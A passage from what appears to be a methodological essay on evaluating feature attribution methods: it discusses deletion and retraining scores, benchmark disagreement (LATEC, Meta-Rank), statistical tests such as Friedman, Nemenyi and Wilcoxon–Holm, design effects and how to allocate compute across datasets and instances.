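Deletion assumes that the replacement value is neutral and that the model responds sensibly to what remains. A photograph with hundreds of grey pixels resembles nothing in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is strange rather than because the pixels mattered. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) therefore limits deletion to 15 per cent of the pixels, and it compares three replacements. The dataset's average colour barely changes pixels that were already close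 to it, random colours add sharp artificial edges, and blurring may leave the information in place. On ImageNet photographs, scores with average and random colours had a correlation of 0.85 for deletion but only 0.54 for insertion.

Tabular data has the same problem. In *BEExAI*, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) computed nine scores on about 50 tabular datasets. They replaced features with zeros because this tends to bring a neural network's output close to zero, and left the effect of that choice to further research. For large language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that removing text can destroy different amounts of information for different explainers. The output may then fall further for one explainer only because more of the text is gone. The paper's scores adjust for the expected loss.

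ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is meant to ensure that the altered images resemble the model's training data. The researcher runs the explainer on every training image, blanks out the top-ranked pixels, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy drops. A large drop is supposed to mean that the explainer found the important pixels.

But the new network can use information that the old one didn't. Suppose a lender's model relies on income before tax, and a faithful explanation ranks it first. When that feature is removed, the retrained model can use income after tax and predict almost as well, so the faithful explanation scores poorly. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark for this reason, and because the shape of the blanked-out area can reveal the class. ROAR also needs a lot of compute, and its score applies to an explainer as a whole,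 not to a single explanation.

### Do the scores agree?

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces LATEC, a benchmark for testing how much the choice of score matters. It covers 17 explainers, three of which use attention weights and so run only on transformers. Of its 20 scores, 11 measure faithfulness, six measure robustness to small changes and three measure complexity. The data are images, three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds, which represent an object's surface as points in space. Each data type has three datasets and three network designs. The benchmark covers 7,560 combinations, with about 327,000 explanations and 378,000 scores.

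In each setting, they ranked the explainers by every score. They then checked whether an explainer's ranks across all the scores for one criterion varied less than random ranks would, using a one-sided Levene test (which compares variances) at the 10 per cent level. With 17 explainers, a random rank has a variance of (17² − 1)/12 = 24, or a standard deviation of 4.9.

On images, the ranks of Occlusion, gradient times input, ScoreCAM and DeepLIFT varied significantly less than random ranks in only about 27 per cent of cases. (ScoreCAM builds its map from the network's internal image features.) Random ranks would meet that standard about 10 per cent of the time, so the scores agree a little. In LATEC's overall image ranking, the 11 faithfulness scores placed Occlusion anywhere from 2nd to 16th. The standard deviation of those ranks is 5.1, slightly more than for random ranks. A test on so few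 ranks can miss real agreement, so the ranks in the other 73 per cent of cases were not necessarily random.

The scores agreed in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over reference inputs drawn from the training data. Where KernelSHAP's scores agreed, they were mostly poor, as shown by its average faithfulness rank of 14.3 out of 17 on images.

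Agreement between scores does not prove them right either. The three complexity scores agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues distrust them because these scores treat every pixel separately. A map with one compact highlighted region counts as more complex than a map with isolated dots, although most people would find the compact region easier to read.

For each score, Klein and colleagues propose taking the median standardised value in every combination of dataset and network, averaging these medians within a data type, and then ranking the explainers. This prevents a score with a wide numerical range from dominating. They report each explainer's mean and median rank, along with the standard deviation of its ranks. A high standard deviation indicates that the scores conflict.

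They recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because it was consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness. But on point clouds, its average faithfulness rank was 8.0 out of 14, slightly below the middle. LIME's average rank was 14.7 out of 17 on images but 5.2 out of 14 on point clouds, the best of any explainer there. The benchmark also has no random explanations to compare with, so even the top-ranked explainer could be poor in absolute terms.

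### Rankings that change with the image and the settings

A score can also contradict itself from one image to the next. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested this with methods from psychology, treating each image as an examiner who ranks the same explainers. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far the examiners agree:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

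where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than chance would produce.

One study scored four explainers, and an edge detector that ignores the network, on a network that classified small images with 86 per cent accuracy. Two of the scores came from deleting pixels in order of attribution, one starting with the highest and the other with the lowest. The third was the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the effect of changing that pixel. The study found that the scores could be unreliable for single explanations and sensitive to how pixels were replaced, and that different scores measured different things.

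Gevaert and colleagues extended the test to 14 explainers and eight image datasets, using 256 images from each dataset. Most scores had low alphas, and the most consistent results came from the two datasets of tiny greyscale images. Which explainer scored better also depended on the dataset. DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several reference images, beat DeepLIFT on 60 to 80 per cent of ImageNet photographs by most scores, but lost to it on most handwritten digits.

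When alpha is low, an average over hundreds of images can still be useful, but it is a poor guide to which explainer will score best on the next image. The best explainer may really differ between images, so a low alpha isn't necessarily a flaw in the score. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes training the network differently to make the rankings more consistent. This may produce steadier scores, but the scores would be for a different network.

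*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) compared three scores on one synthetic and four real tabular datasets. The first, PGI, is the average change in output after adding noise to the top $k$ features. The second, based on ablation, perturbs features in order of importance and tracks the model's performance. The third measures how similar the overall shape of an explainer's output is to that of the other explainers, so if most of the explainers are bad, a bad one is likely to score best.

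Barr and colleagues shuffled a growing share of correct explanations of a logistic regression between instances. A valid score should get steadily worse as this share grows, but only the ablation score did. The similarity score hardly changed until they had shuffled about half of the explanations, and PGI did not change consistently in one direction.

On a dataset of spam emails, the reference input that scored best on PGI for Integrated Gradients depended on $k$. References from the opposite class scored best for $k$ up to 11, a sample of the training data from 12 to 41, and feature medians above that. A researcher who chose $k$ after seeing these results could have made any of the three look best. At one value of $k$, random numbers even scored better on PGI than Integrated Gradients with feature medians.

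*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) varied the setting instead of the score. Its benchmark, Meta-Rank, ranks eight explainers in each of 26 test cases, which combine four image datasets, six networks and two removal orders (most important pixels first or least important first). The paper calls two rankings strongly correlated if Spearman's coefficient is above 0.8. Rankings were strongly correlated in only 2 of 18 comparisons between networks, 5 of 18 between datasets and none of the 9 between removal orders. They were much steadier across stages of training a single network.

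Klein and colleagues, by contrast, found that rankings usually carried over between datasets and networks of the same data type. The difference may come from the range of explainers tested. LATEC includes some that do badly almost everywhere on images, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, which keeps the overall order stable. All eight explainers in Meta-Rank use gradients or similar backward passes, so small changes may reorder them more easily.

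### Rebuilding the model's predictions

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a different kind of score. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, it should be possible to reconstruct the model's predictions from it. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Turn the explanation into one curve per feature, showing the feature's effect at each of its values.
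2. For a new case, read off the effect of each feature and add them up, along with a constant.
3. Compare the totals with the model's predictions on unseen data, using $R^2$. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and negative values are worse than that.

They tested two methods that already produce curves. A partial dependence curve gives the model's average prediction when one feature is set to a given value and the others stay as they are in the data. Accumulated local effects (ALE) adds up the average changes in the prediction over narrow intervals of the feature, which avoids many unrealistic combinations of feature values. For SHAP and LIME, they sorted cases into 20 bins by feature value and averaged the attributions in each bin. Before averaging, they multiplied LIME's slopes by the feature's distance from its mean.

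The study used 13 real datasets, nine synthetic ones and four model families: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. The table gives the average $R^2$ on the real data. The last column gives this average when a regression rescales each curve before the curves are added up.

| Explainer | Curves added as they are | Curves rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
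| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

Rescaling removes most of LIME's deficit. Its regression shrinks coefficients towards zero, so its curves often have a useful shape but are too flat.

The ranking depends on correlation between features. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible additive summary of a model. Accordingly, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence on all five synthetic datasets with independent features, by 0.005 on average. It did better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, by 0.096 on average.

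A small example shows how correlation can help SHAP. Let the model be $x_1x_2$, where both features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. Each partial dependence curve is flat, because the other feature averages zero, so the reconstruction has an $R^2$ of 0. The interventional SHAP value of $x_1$ is $\tfrac12(x_1x_2 - \rho)$. Averaging it over cases with the same $x_1$ gives the curve $\tfrac12\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$, and $x_2$ has a curve of the same form. Together they reach

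$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{(1-\rho^2)^2}{1+\rho^2},$$

which is 0 for independent features and 0.92 for $\rho = 0.8$. The SHAP curves predict the model well because $x_1$ carries information about $x_2$. But someone who read the U-shaped curve as the effect of changing $x_1$ alone would be wrong.

Selbæk and Hammer checked whether the binning was responsible by applying it to the model's predictions without using an explanation method. The resulting curves did worse than those from SHAP, ALE and partial dependence. But this check used rescaled curves, where SHAP's lead over partial dependence is only 0.018, so it provides little evidence about the much larger lead without rescaling.

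A score based on rebuilding predictions from additive curves also gives an explanation no credit for describing interactions. When features are independent, the partial dependence reconstruction sets an upper limit on how much of the model any additive explanation can capture, and comparing a low score with that limit shows whether the explanation or the model is responsible. The limit does not hold when features are correlated. On the real data, 48 per cent of the results for the other explainers exceeded it.

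### Testing scores with damaged explanations

Researchers can test a score on pairs of explanations where one is known to be worse. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a score's diagnosticity as the probability that it ranks the more faithful explanation in a pair higher. Selbæk and Hammer created the pairs by damaging explanations. They added noise of 0.5, 1 or 2 times each curve's standard deviation, or shuffled the curve's values so that each effect was matched to the wrong feature value. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each score rated the intact explanation higher. Guessing would give 50%.

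| Score | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0 | 98.7 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Rebuilt predictions | 93.2 | 96.2 | 98.1 | 99.5 |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| Infidelity | 75.7 | 88.7 | 96.2 | 34.7 |
| Sparseness | 36.8 | 36.1 | 36.4 | 29.1 |
| Complexity | 34.1 | 33.3 | 33.8 | 28.3 |

Infidelity detected noise but usually gave a better score to the shuffled explanation than to the intact one. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that it mainly depends on the size of attributions, which shuffling preserves. Another possible reason is that they used small perturbations. With these, explanations score well on infidelity if they contain slopes, but the curves contain contributions, so even an intact explanation would score badly.

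Sparseness and complexity were wrong about two thirds of the time at every level, because noise tends to inflate a few attributions, which makes the explanation look more concentrated. Neither score was designed to measure faithfulness, but benchmarks often list them beside faithfulness scores, where a better score can be mistaken for a better explanation.

Max-sensitivity's good result depends on the type of damage. Noisy and shuffled curves are jagged, so similar inputs get different explanations. Reversing the sign of every attribution would make an explanation wrong but would not change its max-sensitivity or sparseness.

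Passing the test is also not enough to show that a score can be used to choose between undamaged explainers. Faithfulness correlation and rebuilt predictions both detected damage at least 93 per cent of the time, but their rankings of the four explainers for the same model and data had an average correlation of only 0.45. The two scores often differ on whether SHAP or ALE is better.

### Choosing scores and combining them

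A study should choose its scores, replacement value, perturbation size and $k$ before anyone sees the results, and explain why these choices suit the intended use. Comprehensiveness is relevant if users want to know which change would lower a prediction, and sufficiency is relevant if they want to know which facts are enough to support it.

Every comparison also needs control explanations. Sithakoul and colleagues generate random attributions within the range of each explainer's real ones, and Gevaert and colleagues test whether each explainer scores significantly better than random attributions on the same images. Random attributions are easy to beat, so a study should also include damaged versions of its real explanations, such as shuffled and sign-reversed ones. If a faithfulness score does not distinguish these from the originals on the study's own models, it should not count towards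 the ranking. Researchers need to set the threshold for this test in advance, because otherwise they could use the controls to discard inconvenient scores.

A comparison should report each score separately, with the controls in the same table. Readers can then see whether an explainer ranks first on every score or only on those that resemble its own definition.

There is also a reasonable case for averaging ranks. Single scores are noisy and each has its own bias, so an average over many may be more stable than any one score. Ranks put scores with different units on the same scale, and a developer who has to install one explainer needs some way to choose. A fixed average also makes it harder to report only the most flattering score. Duan and colleagues use a more elaborate version, which compares explainers in pairs and converts the share of test cases each one wins into an overall rating,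 with gradient times input rated highest.

But an average can hide the disagreement that matters most. On LATEC's images, one attention-based explainer ranked first on three faithfulness scores and 16th or 17th on three others. Its average rank of 7.5 suggests that it is fairly good, but none of those six scores supports that conclusion.

Averaging also treats each score as separate evidence. On LATEC's medical scans, three of the 11 faithfulness scores rank all 17 explainers in the same order, so the average counts that order three times. The ranking largely matches the order in which the paper lists the explainers, which could mean that many were tied and the software broke the ties by list order.

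Average ranks also depend on which other explainers are included. Suppose one score ranks A above B and another ranks B above A, so they tie. If a third explainer, C, comes last on the first score and between B and A on the second, A's average rank becomes 2 and B's 1.5. B now wins, although the order of A and B on each score is unchanged. An average is therefore easiest to defend when it covers only scores that measure the same criterion and passed the controls, and when the individual ranks appear next to it.

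## How many datasets, models and predictions does a comparison need?

An average rank can draw on thousands of scores and still come from only a few datasets. LATEC's 7,560 combinations come from nine datasets with three network designs each, or 27 dataset-model pairs. Klein and colleagues applied an average of 14 explainers to each pair and computed 20 scores for each explainer. But each data type has only three datasets, so there are only three cases for judging whether the ranking on images would hold for a new collection of images. Computing ten more scores for each explainer on each pair would raise the number of combinations to 11,340 without adding any datasets.

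The sample size that matters depends on the claim.

| The claim is about | The study needs many |
|---|---|
| One trained model | Instances |
| Models trained in a certain way on one dataset | Training runs |
| New datasets | Datasets |

### Effective sample size

Results from the same dataset tend to resemble each other, so each additional one adds less information than a result from a new dataset. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If a study has $n$ results in equal groups of $m$ per dataset, they carry about as much information about the overall average as

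$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent results. Here $\rho$ is the within-dataset correlation, which is the share of the total variance that lies between datasets. If $\rho$ is 0, every result counts in full. If $\rho$ is 1, all results from a dataset are identical and only the number of datasets counts.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* has 93,510 comparisons from 24 datasets, or about 3,896 per dataset. With an assumed $\rho$ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3,895 × 0.3 ≈ 1,170, so the comparisons are equivalent to about 80 independent ones. Explaining ten times as many instances would barely increase $n_{\text{eff}}$, because it can never exceed the number of datasets divided by $\rho$, which is 24/0.3 = 80. The paper's reported variances between and within datasets imply a higher $\rho$ of about 0.62, which lowers $n_{\text{eff}}$ to 39. Unequal group sizes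 would lower it further.

The paper's confidence intervals do not reflect this. The paper reports that 35.4 per cent of comparisons had a rank correlation below 0.5, with an interval of ±0.31, and attributes the interval's width to differences between datasets. But 93,510 independent comparisons would give exactly ±0.31 percentage points, so the interval does not seem to account for those differences. Eighty independent comparisons would give about ±10 points.

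### The Friedman test and the critical difference

The most common test for several methods on several datasets treats each dataset as one observation. A researcher averages each explainer's scores within a dataset, ranks the $k$ explainers from 1 (best) to $k$, and then averages each explainer's ranks over the $N$ datasets. If the explainers were equally good, every average rank $R_j$ would be close to $(k+1)/2$. The Friedman test measures how far the average ranks spread:

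$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Bigl(R_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\Bigr)^2.$$

Suppose four explainers have average ranks of 1.5, 2, 3 and 3.5 over six datasets. Their squared distances from the middle rank of 2.5 add up to 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.5, so the statistic is 3.6 × 2.5 = 9. This exceeds 7.81, the 5 per cent threshold for a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, so the explainers probably differ. *Expected Similarity Estimation for Large-Scale Batch and Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2016) calls this version too conservative and recommends a correction by Iman and Davenport,

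$$F_F = \frac{(N-1)\chi^2_F}{N(k-1) - \chi^2_F},$$

which is 45/9 = 5 in the example, against a threshold of 3.29.

A significant result does not identify which explainers differ. The Nemenyi test answers that with a single threshold for all pairs, the critical difference:

$$CD = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}.$$

The constant $q$ grows with the number of explainers because, with more pairs to compare, a large difference is more likely to arise by chance. For four explainers at the 5 per cent level, $q$ is 2.57, so the critical difference is 1.91. Only the first and last explainers, which are 2 ranks apart, differ significantly.

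| Explainers | $q$ | $CD$ with 6 datasets | $CD$ with 24 datasets | Datasets needed for $CD$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.34 | 1.35 | 0.68 | 11 |
| 4 | 2.57 | 1.91 | 0.96 | 22 |
| 6 | 2.85 | 3.08 | 1.54 | 57 |
| 7 | 2.95 | 3.68 | 1.84 | 82 |

Each extra explainer makes it harder to separate the others. Fourteen explainers ran on all of LATEC's image networks. With that many explainers and three datasets, the critical difference would be about 11.5 ranks, and the largest possible gap is 13. *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?* (2018) compared six procedures on 13 datasets. The critical difference was 2.09 ranks, and on one of the two performance measures no two procedures differed by that much.

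*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) compared seven methods that turn SHAP values into text. With only six datasets, the average ranks of two methods had to differ by 3.68, on a scale from 1 to 7, to be significantly different under the Nemenyi test. On one of the twelve metrics, the Friedman test gave a p-value below 0.001, yet none of the 21 pairs of methods differed significantly under the Nemenyi test. The three strongest methods did not differ significantly on any metric, and Cedro and Martens suggest that these methods converge on comparable scores. The Nemenyi test cannot support that conclusion, because even a gap of 3.6 ranks would have been non-significant.

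The comparison covered 30 explained instances per dataset. Explaining 3,000 would have made the ranking on each dataset more reliable, but the threshold would still have been 3.68, because its formula does not include the number of instances.

### Objections to ranks

An explainer's average rank depends on which other explainers a study includes, so whether two explainers differ significantly can depend on this too. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) shows this with published results for time-series classifiers on 108 datasets. Replacing one weak classifier with another made two of the remaining classifiers swap places in the ranking and made the difference between them significant, although neither one's results had changed.

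Ranks also ignore the size of differences. *MARS* (Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek, 2026) gives an example with 40 datasets. On half of them, method A scores 0.95 and method B scores 0.50. On the other half, A scores 0.94 and B scores 0.95. Method C always scores 0.30. A and B both have an average rank of 1.5, although A is far better on half the datasets and barely worse on the rest.

Their remedy multiplies each rank by a weight: the distance between the best and worst scores on a dataset, divided by the method's distance from the worst score. In the example, A gets 1.52 and B gets 3.75, where lower is better. But the weights depend on the worst method's score. If C scored 0 instead of 0.30, B's result would improve to 2.4, and if C scored 0.49 on the first half, B's result would rise above 46. The weighting therefore makes the results more sensitive to which methods a study includes. The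 mean difference between A and B is 0.22 regardless of C's scores.

### Paired tests

A paired test uses only the two explainers being compared. For each of the $N$ datasets, the researcher subtracts one explainer's average score from the other's. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks these differences by absolute size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones dominate, so large differences count for more than small ones.

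Testing many pairs produces false positives. If seven explainers were equally good, testing all 21 pairs at the 5 per cent level would yield about one significant result on average. To reduce this risk, Holm's procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the $i$-th with $0.05/(m-i+1)$, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

Rajabinasab and colleagues describe this combination of Wilcoxon tests and Holm's correction as more powerful than the Nemenyi test, but with very few datasets it cannot detect any difference. The smallest p-value that an exact two-sided Wilcoxon test can produce is $2/2^N$ for $N$ datasets, or 0.031 for six. Four explainers make six pairs, so Holm's first threshold is 0.05/6, or 0.0083, and no pair can reach significance with six datasets. A comparison of four explainers needs at least eight datasets, and a comparison of seven needs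 at least ten.

Holm's procedure also makes the results depend again on which methods a study includes. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues took four classifiers and added every possible set of four others from a pool of 19. The 3,876 sets produced four patterns of significance among the original four classifiers, and the most common pattern appeared in only 48 per cent of the sets. The researchers therefore prefer to leave p-values uncorrected and show them next to the mean difference and the number of wins, ties and losses. For example, one classifier beat another on 63 datasets, tied on 10 and lost on 35, with a mean difference in accuracy of 0.012 and a p-value of 0.002.

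Any report should include the mean difference and the counts. Dropping the correction for multiple comparisons is harder to justify when researchers search all pairs for a winner. It is better to choose a few comparisons in advance, such as a new explainer against each of three established ones, and correct only for those. Adding another explainer to the results table then does not change the significance thresholds.

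### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model analyses all the individual scores together and represents their grouping explicitly. A simple version for the score of explainer $e$ on dataset $j$, trained model $m$ and instance $i$ is

$$y_{ejmi} = \mu + \alpha_e + u_j + v_{ej} + w_{ejm} + \varepsilon_{ejmi}.$$

The goal is to estimate $\alpha_e$, the explainer's average advantage. The other terms are random: $u_j$ raises or lowers all scores on a dataset, $v_{ej}$ is one explainer's extra advantage on that dataset, $w_{ejm}$ is its extra advantage on one trained model, and $\varepsilon_{ejmi}$ is the remaining variation between instances.

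The term $v_{ej}$ matters most and is easy to forget. When two explainers run on the same dataset, $u_j$ cancels out of the difference between them, but $v_{ej}$ does not. Leaving out $v_{ej}$ means assuming that the difference is the same on every dataset.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* fits a model of this incomplete kind, with a random effect only for each dataset's overall level. It compares types of model pair instead of explainers, and estimates that agreement is 0.261 higher between two tree models than between a tree and a linear model. The standard error of this gap is about 0.0014, smaller than the 0.0019 obtained by treating all comparisons as independent. If the gap varied between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error would be 0.15/√24 ≈ 0.031 and the 95 per cent interval would run from 0.20 to 0.32. The paper's interval, from 0.257 to 0.265,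 is about 16 times narrower.

The gap would still be well above zero. The paper found it in 23 of 24 datasets. If each dataset were equally likely to show a gap in either direction, a split this uneven would occur about three times in a million. Twenty-four datasets can therefore be enough to detect a large and consistent effect, but not to measure it to three decimal places.

Mixed-effects models need enough datasets to estimate how much $v_{ej}$ varies. With five or six, the estimate is very rough and the software may return zero. A zero estimate removes the term from the analysis without warning in the final table.

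### Resampling whole datasets

The bootstrap makes fewer assumptions. In a study with 24 datasets, the researcher draws 24 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher keeps all the models, instances and explainers for each drawn dataset, then recomputes the difference of interest. After repeating the whole process 10,000 times, the researcher takes the middle 95 per cent of the resulting differences as the interval.

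Resampling individual instances or comparisons estimates only how much the result would change with other instances from the same datasets. The narrow interval in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* comes from 10,000 resamples, and its width suggests that the paper resampled individual comparisons.

The dataset bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few datasets. With 24 datasets, its interval for an average difference is about 93 per cent as wide as the standard t interval, but with six it is only about 70 per cent as wide. In small studies, the t interval on the per-dataset differences is safer.

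### Several models per dataset

A study with three models on each of ten datasets has 30 dataset-model pairs, but these are not 30 independent observations, because models trained on the same dataset share its features, correlations and noise. If the explainers' results on such models had a correlation of 0.6, the design-effect formula would make the 30 pairs worth about 14 independent ones. Using all 30 pairs instead of the ten datasets as observations in a Friedman test of four explainers would lower the critical difference from 1.48 to 0.86 without accounting for this correlation.

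The simplest remedy is to average over the models within each dataset before ranking, which keeps $N$ at ten. If explainers rank differently on trees and on neural networks, analyzing each model family separately is more informative than averaging.

Unlike datasets, model families are also chosen deliberately by researchers. Results for a residual network, an EfficientNet and a transformer apply to those designs and are weak evidence about a fourth design. Training runs are random draws, and Klein and colleagues did not retrain their networks with other seeds, so in LATEC a difference between two designs on one dataset could partly be due to chance in training.

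### Missing cells

LATEC has 17 explainers and 27 dataset-model pairs, but 81 of the 459 possible combinations are missing. The three attention-based explainers were not run on the 18 pairs without a transformer, which leaves out 54 combinations. The other 27 are missing because ScoreCAM and two similar methods were not run on the nine point-cloud pairs.

When some explainers lack results for some models, a simple average of the available scores can reverse a ranking. Suppose explainer A scores 0.5 on a convolutional network and 0.8 on a transformer, while explainer C runs only on the transformer and scores 0.75. C's average of 0.75 is higher than A's 0.65, although A did better on the only network they share.

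The Friedman test requires a complete table, so researchers often drop data to get one. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues kept 108 of 128 datasets, partly because some classifiers had no published results on the others. For LATEC, one could compare all 17 explainers on the image transformers alone, and separately compare the 14 that ran on every image network. A mixed-effects model can instead use all the available results. In the example, it would place C 0.05 below A, on the assumption that C would have trailed A by the same amount on the convolutional network. That assumption is meaningless if an explainer cannot run on that network, and reporting separate tables is then more honest.

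Gaps due to incompatibility are known before the study starts. But cells left empty because an explainer crashed or ran out of time may be the hardest cases, so excluding them could make the explainer look better than it is.

### Crossed and partial designs

In a fully crossed design, every explainer runs on every model and every dataset. Only part of this is worth the compute. All explainers should explain the same instances on the same trained models, because the difficulty of an instance then cancels out of the comparison. If one explainer is very slow, it can run on a random subset of the instances, and comparisons with it should use only that subset.

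A study does not have to train every model family on every dataset. Suppose it has four families and can train 48 models. A crossed design, with every family on every dataset, would cover 12 datasets. A partial design could instead train two families on each of 24 datasets, using each of the six pairs of families on four datasets. Each family would still appear on 12 datasets, and the study would have twice as many datasets for comparing explainers. But any two families would share only four datasets instead of 12, so the partial design suits a study of explainers better than a study of model families.

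### Choosing datasets

Ideally, the datasets would be a random sample from a well-defined population, but benchmark collections are not. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues add that researchers often tune their methods on the same benchmarks they later use for testing. They therefore recommend treating a p-value as a description of how strongly two methods differ on the benchmark, not as a forecast for other data. A study can reduce these problems by setting its dataset selection rules before running any explainer and by leaving out datasets that the explainers' developers used.

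Variety in the properties that affect explanations, such as the number of features and the correlation between them, matters more than variety of subject. The 24 datasets in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* have between 4 and 856 features, but the median is 20 and only two have more than 100. Only six have more than 50, and these include word counts, sonar signals and two sets of handwritten digits, so a difference between these six and the other datasets could come from the kind of data instead of the number of features.

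The paper reports that agreement between models falls as the number of features grows, with a correlation of −0.251 and a p-value below 0.001. But each dataset has a fixed number of features, and there are only 24 datasets. A correlation of −0.251 across 24 datasets has a p-value of about 0.24. The reported p-value is possible only if thousands of comparisons from the same dataset are counted as separate evidence about the effect of the number of features.

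A better plan is to divide the candidate datasets into groups before choosing. Three ranges of width (for example, under 15 features, 15 to 50, and over 50) and three levels of average absolute correlation between features make nine groups. Drawing four datasets at random from each group gives 36 and prevents the wide datasets from also being the most correlated ones. If some groups have too few candidates, the study should report which ones it could not fill. Altered copies of a dataset, such as versions with some columns removed, help isolate the effect of width but still count as one dataset in the analysis.

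Finding out whether dataset width changes the comparison takes more data than the comparison itself. If half the datasets are narrow and half are wide, the difference between the two halves' averages has twice the standard error of the overall average, so estimating it with the same precision takes four times as many datasets.

### Instances, seeds and compute

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports a time of 24 hours for explaining 9,000 instances on one graphics processor. That is 9.6 seconds per explanation, and each explanation uses about 100,000 model evaluations.

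One hundred instances would have taken 16 minutes, so a study of new datasets could use the time for one full test set to explain 100 instances from each of 90 datasets. The instances should be a random sample of the test set, since choosing the first hundred rows or only confident predictions could favour one explainer.

A comparison has enough instances per dataset when sampling them adds little to the variation between datasets. Suppose the difference between two explainers has a standard deviation of 0.3 across instances within a dataset and 0.1 between datasets. With 90 instances per dataset, each dataset's average has a sampling variance of 0.09/90 = 0.001, a tenth of the between-dataset variance of 0.01. Adding more instances could therefore reduce the total variance of 0.011 by at most 0.001.

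For average scores, it is usually better to run an explainer once on many instances than several times on a few. If $\sigma_I^2$ is the variance between instances and $\sigma_R^2$ the variance between reruns, $r$ runs on each of $n$ instances give an average with a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_R^2/r}{n}.$$

With a fixed total of $T = nr$ runs, this equals $(r\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_R^2)/T$, which is smallest at $r = 1$.

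Measuring the noise still requires reruns, but two per instance are enough if there are many instances. Five runs give ten pairs, but because the pairs overlap, they provide only as much information about squared distances as four separate pairs.

If the claim is about new datasets, adding a dataset gives more information than retraining on an old one with a different seed. Finding out how much retraining matters still requires at least two runs per model on some of the datasets. For models that hardly respond to the seed, these runs should also resample the training data.

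### A plan for 120 hours

Suppose a team wants to know which of four explainers scores best on new tabular datasets, and has 120 hours on one graphics processor. It takes two hours to prepare each dataset and to tune and train three models on it. Each explainer takes 9.6 seconds per explanation, so all four take 38.4 seconds per instance. This is a cautious estimate, because gradient methods would be much faster.

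For the difference between two explainers, the team assumes a standard deviation of 0.10 between datasets ($\sigma_D$), 0.05 between trained models on the same dataset ($\sigma_M$) and 0.30 between instances ($\sigma_I$). Each model gets its own random draw of $n$ test instances. With $N$ datasets, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_M^2}{3N} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{3Nn}.$$

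Every row of the table uses up the budget, apart from rounding.

| Datasets | Instances per model | Instances in total | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 562 | 10,116 | ±0.109 |
| 12 | 250 | 9,000 | ±0.067 |
| 24 | 93 | 6,696 | ±0.045 |
| 40 | 31 | 3,720 | ±0.035 |
| 50 | 12 | 1,800 | ±0.033 |

The design with 50 datasets uses less than a fifth as many instances as the one with six, and its interval is less than a third as wide. If one explainer's observed lead over another were 0.05, the interval would include zero with six or 12 datasets but not with 24 or more. Adding unlimited instances to the six-dataset design would leave its interval at ±0.109 to three decimal places, because $\sigma_D^2/N$ shrinks only with the number of datasets.

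Forty datasets are a better choice than 50. The interval is only slightly wider, and 93 instances per dataset, instead of 36, are enough to show where the explainers differ. The choice is also less sensitive to the assumptions. If the standard deviation between datasets were 0.05, the interval would be ±0.021 with 40 datasets and ±0.022 with 50. A pilot study of four datasets could easily misestimate that standard deviation by a factor of two, so the team should compute the table for several values before deciding.

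With 40 datasets, each of the nine groups of width and correlation would contain four or five. The team could also spend five of the 31 explanations per model and explainer on reruns, leaving 26 different instances. This would measure each explainer's noise on 600 instances and widen the interval only from ±0.0347 to ±0.0350. Before starting, the team names three comparisons, each between a favoured explainer and one of the others, and corrects for those three. The main analysis is a t interval on the 40 per-dataset differences, with a bootstrap over datasets as a check. If the team also reports average ranks, the critical difference is 0.74.

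A lender that only wants to choose an explainer for its own model should spend the budget on instances rather than on more datasets and models. It doesn't need to generalise beyond its one dataset and one model, so the only remaining variation is between instances. After two hours of preparation, 118 hours are enough for about 11,000 instances, and the interval shrinks to ±0.006.

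## How should failure rates of explanations be counted and reported?

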